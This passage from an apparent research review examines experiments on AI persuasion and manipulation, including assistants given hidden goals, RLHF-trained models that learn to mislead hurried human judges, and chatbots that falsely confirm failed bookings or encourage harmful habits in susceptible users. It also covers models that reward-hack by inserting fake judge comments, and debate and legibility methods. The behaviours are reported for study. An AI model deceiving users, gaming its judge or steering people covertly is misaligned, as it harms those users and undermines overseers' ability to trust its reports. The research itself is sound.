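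Both sides of an ordinary policy debate have plenty of true facts to use, but someone defending a false conspiracy theory has fewer. A model that looks for accurate facts may end up arguing against the theory. This may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to be accurate made the AI much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

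Many of the same researchers later tested whether AI could beat expert human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI models still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. The models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points on policy positions. When people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

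These results measure influence but don't show whether it was good or bad. There is no correct amount to give out of £1, and someone who gives 21 pence more may have learned what the charity does or may just have given in. The policy questions don't have known answers either. An AI that was better than any human at explaining the evidence could produce the same figures as one that was better at manipulation.

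The researchers traced the AI's advantage to the length and speed of its messages. When they limited both to the debaters' levels, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

People were also almost completely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims explained only about 0.25% of the variation in that sense. An overseer's feeling that an AI is being honest is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

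The AI's effect on policy views had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That may be some comfort for voters who hear from many sources before an election, but it is less so for an overseer, because the effect may only need to last until they approve a system.

### Why the studies disagree about a truth advantage

Prior confidence explains part of the disagreement. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage mainly among people who were already confident, and Costello and colleagues excluded such people by requiring a starting belief between 25 and 75. Their finding that truth had no consistent advantage therefore applies to people who are unsure, and doesn't contradict a truth advantage among people who know the subject. Whether the persuader is a human or an AI may also matter. In the one experiment where Jones and colleagues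 also used human persuaders, the truth advantage was significant for the humans but not for the AI.

The topic affects how much honest material the false side can use, and it can also affect what people already know. In the quiz, people working alone were right 70 percent of the time, so even a useless adviser would have appeared to persuade people more often when assigned the true answer. The COVID-19 consultancies had the same problem.

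The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI. After debunking, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points with any model, although with most models private beliefs had moved about as far in both directions. Measuring only posts would therefore have shown a large truth advantage. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation.

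The rules given to an AI can create a truth advantage, making it more persuasive on the true side than on the false side, even when the people it tries to persuade are no different. GPT-4o had a clear truth advantage when it had to be accurate, but none when it was allowed to invent evidence.

Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose an AI moves people by 12 points whenever it argues for something, true or false. When told to defend a falsehood, it complies 60 percent of the time and argues for the truth the other 40 percent. The average movement toward the falsehood is then

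$$0.6\times 12-0.4\times 12=2.4\text{ points},$$

compared with 12 toward the truth. The experiment would show a truth advantage of almost 10 points, although people were just as easy to mislead as to inform.

When GPT-5.2 was told to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21 percent of conversations and argued against them in most of the others, so belief in them fell by 14 points on average. This behavior helps protect against people who want to use the model to spread falsehoods, but it is weak evidence of whether people can recognize a false argument. An AI trying to mislead its overseer wouldn't refuse to argue for a falsehood, so the results from conversations in which the AI did argue for one are more relevant to oversight.

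## Assistants with hidden goals or randomly assigned preferences

Many decisions people bring to an AI assistant have no single correct answer. There may be no fact about which fitness tracker someone should buy, and two competent analysts can define a farm's productivity differently without either being wrong. Experimenters who study such decisions need some other standard to compare people's choices with, and the same shift in choices can mean quite different things under different standards.

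### Decisions built to have a right answer

Benton and colleagues (2024) invented a business decision so that they would know the correct answer. Participants had 30 minutes to make the decision, using 40,000 words of source material and an AI assistant that the researchers had told either to be useful or to sabotage them. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), 19 percent chose wrongly with the helpful assistant and 56 percent with the most aggressive saboteur. Reading the documents at 250 words a minute would take more than two and a half hours, so participants had to trust the assistant for most of what they knew about the material. The informed benchmark is roughly what the same person would have decided with time to read everything.

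*The Illusion of Choice*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested assistants that base their answers on documents they look up. The researchers planted false documents and also told the assistant to reframe what it found. They knew the best choice because the decision was synthetic. The manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for AI agents making the decision on someone's behalf.

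Flawless reasoning from a forged document also leads to the wrong choice, so these drops don't show that anyone reasoned badly. Because the experiment combined forged documents with slanted summaries, we can't tell from it how much harm the slant would do if the documents were genuine.

When people then saw new evidence, only 40 percent corrected their initial decision, compared with 93 percent of the AI agents. This shows the risk of treating a person's second judgment as the better one, as Lau and Redlawsk did with votes and Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy beliefs. Many people in this experiment stuck with a bad choice, and without a known correct answer, they would have looked unaffected by the manipulation.

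Even after disclosure, only 60 percent of the people who had used the manipulated assistant recognized the manipulation, and the false-positive rate was 30 percent. Suppose 1,000 people with the same error rates each used an assistant, and 50 of those assistants were manipulative. Thirty people would correctly suspect manipulation and 285 would wrongly suspect it, so about nine in ten suspicions would be wrong.

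### An option that researchers designed to be best

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) studied more ordinary decisions. Its 233 participants each considered three purchases (such as a weight-loss medication) or three emotional problems (such as a fight with a close friend). Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. The inferior purchases were a product that didn't exist, one that did more than the buyer needed, and one that created dependence, for example through a subscription. The inferior responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant, and rated them again.

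Some participants had a neutral assistant working for their benefit, others had one with a hidden goal, and the rest had one with a hidden goal and a list of established psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the instructions expressed the hidden goal as a score, giving the assistant 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best one.

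| Decision | Assistant | Moved to an inferior option | Moved to the best option | Called the assistant helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases | Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases | Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
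| Emotional problems | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the hidden goal changed people's choices. The conclusion that it changed them for the worse relies on the researchers' ranking of the options, which is more convincing for some options than for others. For example, no informed buyer wants a product that doesn't exist, but some people with a difficult friend might decide to withdraw after full reflection.

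The neutral assistant's results on purchases also raise doubts about the ranking. It moved nearly as many people to an inferior option as to the best one, and the paper's abstract gives an even higher figure for inferior options, 35.8 percent. The assistant may have advised people poorly, or people may have wanted things the ranking left out. The experiment also had no group that decided without an AI, so the gap between the assistants combines any good done by the neutral assistant with the harm done by the other.

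The scoring made the hidden goal unusually hostile, because the assistant earned points for keeping people away from the best option even when they didn't choose its favourite. A shop's assistant earning commission on one brand would have no reason to steer customers away from the best product if that product belonged to the brand. The shifts may therefore be larger than ordinary commercial incentives would cause. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

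Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The assistant with these tactics often made a choice sound enjoyable, doing so in 30 percent of its replies about purchases and 46 percent of those about emotional problems. In the purchase scenarios, participants mentioned a possible ulterior motive about twice as often with this assistant as with the one that had only the hidden goal. Some of the tactics may have been obvious enough to put people on guard.

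The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Nonalgorithmic reports that this version estimates shifts of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The new title no longer mentions manipulation, and it fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that advice with a hidden purpose moved people toward options the researchers considered worse, but it provides much less evidence about whether the advice did this by impairing their reasoning.

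### Measuring the process and the outcome separately

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour because they see the process and the outcome as different harms. In their view, trying to get around someone's reasoning is objectionable even if it fails, while the outcome is harmful only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is against the person's interests.

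Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read information cards. Afterwards, they rated the belief again and took two behavioural tests, one asking for a commitment in principle and one involving money. The researchers gave the AI a covert goal in every conversation. In some, they also told it to use particular manipulative cues, while in others they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

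Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers asked for them and 8.8 percent when they didn't. The second figure is more troubling than it looks, because a conversation contains several replies. If cues occurred independently, the chance of at least one in five replies would be

$$1-(1-0.088)^5\approx 37\%,$$

compared with 84 percent when the AI had instructions to use them.

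A tester can count cues before a model's release without recruiting anyone to talk to it. But the count didn't consistently predict how far people moved, so these results don't support using it in place of expensive human experiments. One possible reason is that cues can backfire, as the tactics may have done for some of Sabour and colleagues' participants. An AI might also use more cues on people who resist, in which case a high count would partly reflect their resistance.

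Another weakness is that the outcome measure relies on invented funds and supplements in the finance and health tasks. Using invented products protected participants from real harm and ensured that nobody already knew them. But the funds have no future returns and the supplements have no effect on the body, so there is no fact about which one a fully informed person would choose. The researchers' definition requires a harmful outcome to be against the person's interests, and nothing in these tasks determines whether a participant's choice was.

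The card readers' information was as one-sided as the AI's, so their choices can't serve as the benchmark. Researchers could create one by writing a complete description of each fictional fund and having another group read all of it before choosing. They could then see whether the conversation moved people toward or away from that group's choices.

Research ethics also limit what researchers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which no ethical experiment could inflict. Their experiments used small stakes as a stand-in for such harm. The results also differed between domains and countries, so success in selling an invented supplement in one country may poorly predict how people elsewhere would respond on public policy.

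### Showing people the tactics

Smith and colleagues tested whether people are harder to steer when they can see the tactics an AI is using. In their October 2026 experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they had chosen from a short list. The AI had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the tactic, the phrase that contained it and the goal it might serve.

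People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the AI's objective on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it. Part of both shifts might have happened without the AI, because the list offered each person topics they had given low belief ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This drift wouldn't affect the 12-point difference between the groups. If it accounted for two points of each shift, the interface would have prevented about 90 percent of the AI's effect, rather than the published 78 percent.

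The experiment doesn't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so a warning that made people distrust any assistant would have looked just as successful. Participants with the interface also rated the AI as less capable and its advice as less helpful. Testing whether people can tell the difference would require adding an honest assistant, preferably with some false tags on its replies.

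The interface also had information a real one would lack. The AI planned each tactic before writing its reply, and DISARM took the tags from that plan. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. Studies that count manipulative cues face a similar problem, since labels this unreliable could hide a real link between the cues and whether they work.

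Even with the warnings, people challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages. They disputed its claims in 28.4 percent and offered no resistance in 40.5 percent. People who offered no resistance in more of their messages tended to move further toward the AI's objective. This correlation doesn't show that resisting protected anyone, because people who were already unconvinced would argue more.

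### Letting a coin choose the agent's preference

Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end its advisory programme. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent but hadn't defined productivity. The study used no informed benchmark.

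Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to settle four questions of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time or adjust for differences between farms at a single point;
- whether to assess only the enrolled farms or the whole membership;
- whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produce.

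Both answers to each question were defensible. A separate coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and another decided whether it would favour expanding the programme or ending it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

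If the agent had no influence, analysts would choose yield per hectare equally often whichever way the coin fell. The coin flip is unrelated to farming or to an analyst's training or taste, so a reliable difference must come from the agent, whichever answer is better. If the AI picked its own side, people might follow it because it was right, and the coin flip rules out that explanation.

The researchers registered four effects for testing, all shown in the table. One was the lean effect on the analytical decisions, where analysts went with the agent 86 percent of the time.

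| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four questions of method | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched. This is the best evidence in the study that the agent could change existing opinions as well as shape new ones. But such cases may have been a minority, since KIberblick reports that on 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

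The smaller effect on the final recommendation isn't very reassuring. With only 50 analysts, a p-value of 0.069 implies a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be large. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the estimate. Analysts would naturally recommend expanding the programme if the agent led them to a method that gave a 6 percent gain, and ending it if the method gave 1 percent. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four questions of method predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

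According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The participants knew their methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist with twenty years of experience measuring yields might hold firmer views.

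Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Researchers who have seen some of the results can, even unintentionally, choose an analysis that favors the outcome they want. It would be hard to produce a 72-point effect that way, so the late registration matters more for results close to the threshold of significance, such as the effect on recommendations. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides.

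The agent also showed preferences when the researchers assigned it none, choosing the same five options in 91 percent of runs. This makes the experiment more relevant to ordinary work, but it doesn't show that analysts would follow an agent's natural preferences as often as assigned ones, since an agent might not argue for them as persistently. If analysts did follow them, ten teams using the same model would tend to make the same choices, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

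The agent may also have reduced errors. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (凤凰网, 2026) reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it. However, it also reports that only 11 analysts worked without AI, and that they had chosen to. The 55 percent therefore represents six analyses, and those analysts may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the improvement is real, it shows that an AI can reduce errors while steering choices that no error check covers, such as the choice between two measures of yield when neither is a mistake.

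### Whether honest, one-sided advice is manipulation

The agent's behaviour arguably fits Smith and colleagues' definition of manipulation as covert steering. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, and it rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently. 凤凰网 quotes Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, as calling the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation.

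The case is harder to decide if manipulation is defined as impairing someone's reasoning, because the agent gave real reasons and the analysts could have asked for the opposing ones. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses little by accepting the one her assistant prefers. People may also leave an argument unexamined even when the AI did nothing to prevent them from examining it.

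The analysts' later explanations of their choices fit both readings. In them, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI doesn't fully reveal its influence, which seems right. But not mentioning the agent is weak evidence that the analysts didn't notice its influence. They had been asked to justify their choices, and people usually repeat a colleague's good argument without naming the colleague. An analyst who repeated an argument may have found it convincing, or may have needed a reason for something she had already accepted. Of the analysts, 52 percent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but this is less striking than it sounds because the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was the uncertain one.

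The experiment had no substitute for the analysts' idealized judgment, but the lean effect does allow a conditional estimate of how often their choices went against it. Decisions that an analyst would have made the same way whichever side the agent took contribute nothing to the 72 points, so the coin must have determined at least 72 percent of the choices. Suppose that every analyst's idealized judgment favoured one of the two options. The coin would then have pointed the wrong way about half the time, and the share of choices that went against idealized judgment would be at least

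$$\tfrac12\times 72\%=36\%.$$

If full reflection would have left the analysts indifferent between the two answers, the share could be zero. Some indifference is likely because the researchers chose questions on which both answers were defensible. But one answer may still be best for a particular analyst, even if the profession is divided, given what she thinks the board wants to achieve. For example, a board worried about food supply has reason to consider yield per hectare, while one worried about its members' incomes has reason to consider costs.

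Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Analysts given a two-sided agent would also provide an informed benchmark. Suppose 70 percent of them chose yield per hectare, compared with 86 percent of analysts whose one-sided agent favoured it and 14 percent of those whose agent opposed it. The same honest style of argument would then have moved choices 16 points from the benchmark when the agent favoured yield per hectare and 56 points when it opposed it.

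## Training models to win a judge's approval

In most experiments so far, researchers told an AI which side to take or which tricks to use. Some researchers leave those instructions out and reward a model whenever a judge approves of its answer. They then measure whether approval becomes a less reliable sign of correctness. If the model starts misleading people, it does so because misleading them earned rewards. Irving and Askell worried about this outcome when they asked how good the human judgments used to train AI were.

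Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the chatbot by trial and error so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a judge approves 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 70 right, but the judge approves 69 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 72 to 96 percent, so the model looks much better to the developer, but the judge's discernment, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, has fallen from 60 percentage points to about 9.

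### People who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this drift with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY reading questions and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. The 35 people who judged the reading answers could see the passage but had three minutes. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests on it. The known answers came from people with no time limit, so the study compares judgments made in a hurry with those of people who had more time.

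For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
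|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

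After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

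Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the table still shows that people with a few minutes can fall for such answers, but it is much weaker evidence that standard training produces them.

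### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train chatbots on free feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up. A chatbot often has some information about the user, so it can learn to treat users differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI models playing the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to respond badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.

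The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second task reward such encouragement. Those users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

Averaging over all users would nearly hide this targeting. If a chatbot misled every susceptible user and nobody else, the average effect would be 2 percentage points, and an experiment with 500 randomly chosen people would include about ten of its targets. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

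Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

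The users were simulated, and the researchers' instructions determined what those users would reward. The study therefore shows that models can learn through training to find a small susceptible group, but not how many such people exist. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though all the models date from 2024.

When the researchers let the chatbot write private reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply. But it suggests a problem for definitions of manipulation that rely on intent, since a tester looking for a stated plan to exploit the user would rarely have found one.

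### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Someone who rates a shop's chatbot right after talking to it is partly rating how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards, so that the judgment made in hindsight serves as the informed benchmark.

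In a simplified version of their argument, a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it doesn't. Let $b$ be her belief after the conversation that it does, and $q$ the actual chance. Her expected value before and after she finds out is

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=2b-1,\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=2q-1.$$

If the chatbot talks her into 90 percent confidence when the real chance is 20 percent, the immediate value is 0.8 and the hindsight value is −0.6. An honest chatbot would have led her to buy nothing, and the value would have been 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the false claim, while hindsight ratings penalize it. The chatbot can raise $b$ by exaggerating, but it can't change $q$. It also can't change the simulator's estimate of $q$, even if that estimate is wrong, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. A badly wrong estimate could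 still reward bad advice.

An AI model played the customers during training, including those who gave immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people, giving each person a requirement such as 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

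The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. The second ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. The researchers also measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. Regret was 64 percent with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second. A company that collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot trained on hindsight.

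Like the corrections in the conspiracy experiments, the second ratings come close to the counterfactual test, but participants weren't fully informed. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new, so they had no basis for giving a lower second rating to a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Buyers didn't learn whether a cheaper product would also have met the requirement. The method also needs a simulator that can predict the consequences of a decision. This is easy with a table of product features but much harder when the effects unfold in several stages.

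### Training models to write checkable answers

Rewarding correctness instead of approval can still leave an overseer poorly informed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

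The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns from known answers to predict whether a solution is correct. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, so in this study they do instruct a model to mislead. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that convince it. The researchers then use the sneaky solutions to train a new verifier and repeat the game.

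Kirchner and colleagues define an ideal outcome with two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. No one can test every possible prover, so the researchers measured how long new sneaky provers took to find a weakness in the verifier. The provers generally took longer after more rounds of training.

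By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than that model. It solved fewer than a model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. The benefit to people is encouraging because the training used only small AI verifiers. But in a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. The method also needs known answers for training, which overseers will often lack.

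### Training debaters against each other

Debate could provide a training reward even when the correct answers aren't known, because a debater can win by exposing its opponent's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this in 2024 with an AI judge trained on human verdicts from the hidden-text experiments. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as debaters trained against copies of themselves. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

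The debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with a different AI judge (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on one judge. But rebuttals seemed to matter little, since judges were right 77 percent of the time after debates and 75 percent after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

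Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker AI judge supplied the reward, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the intended task better. They tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It equals the judge's discernment $D$ times a factor that depends on $r$, the share of answers that are right, and $s$, the share the judge accepts:

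$$\text{MCC}=D\,\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{s(1-s)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the score falls from 0.61 to 0.20 as approval rises.

Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

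Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether this would hold for questions without clear answers.

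The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a word limit. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably teach models to exploit the judge. The critic also stopped following instructions to confirm correct solutions, because it earned more reward by attacking them. It invented quotations from the solution when it faced a weakened judge.

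Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Training can therefore improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts worse. A developer who wants only the answers might accept that, but an overseer who relies on the verdicts would reject some correct solutions.

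Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, debate with an untrained critic did no better than using no critic. But they cite work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts and found that optimizing the critic added little.

Elasky and colleagues measured whether debate would give a developer better verdicts to train on, but did no training themselves. In the three model pairings where debate helped, judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the work themselves less often once a critic had spoken. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate helps only when the judge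 is above a certain level of ability.

### AI judges in place of people

Training requires far more verdicts than people can easily provide, so all these studies used automatic rewards. Only three then tested the results on people.

| Study | Source of reward in training | Judges in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Imitations of human ratings, or simple program tests | People |
| Williams and colleagues | AI models playing users | AI models |
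| Liang and colleagues | AI model playing customers | People |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small AI verifiers and known answers | AI verifiers and people |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | AI judge that had learned from human verdicts | AI judges |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI judge | The same AI judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Weaker AI judge | The same AI judge |
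| Elasky and colleagues | No training | Weaker AI judges |

None of the debate-training studies tested human judges, and results from AI judges could overstate or understate the danger. They may overstate it because a fake comment from the judge would probably fool few people. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found AI judges of mathematics easy to exploit. Studies with AI judges may understate the benefits of debate too, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debates helped people more consistently than they helped AI judges. But people may fall for emotional or flattering arguments that an AI judge ignores, and training against that judge would not reveal this weakness.

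A substitute that agrees well with people isn't necessarily safe to train against. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the two easy tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. People also accepted more of the faulty programs written by the model that learned to pass those tests.

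## Records of real conversations and field experiments

In ordinary use, people ask an AI their own questions, and nobody tells it which side to argue or has a list of correct answers. Researchers can read records of these conversations to see what people asked and what the AI replied, but they can't see what those people would have thought without the AI. In a field experiment, researchers alter an AI that people use in daily life and compare those people with others who use the unaltered version.

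### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't match those values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressing her into the view that economic needs come first, or writing a public comment for her that misstates her position.

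This definition is close to a comparison with idealized judgment. But a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also checked conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the distortion had happened. The rate of severe action distortion in the table comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

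| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
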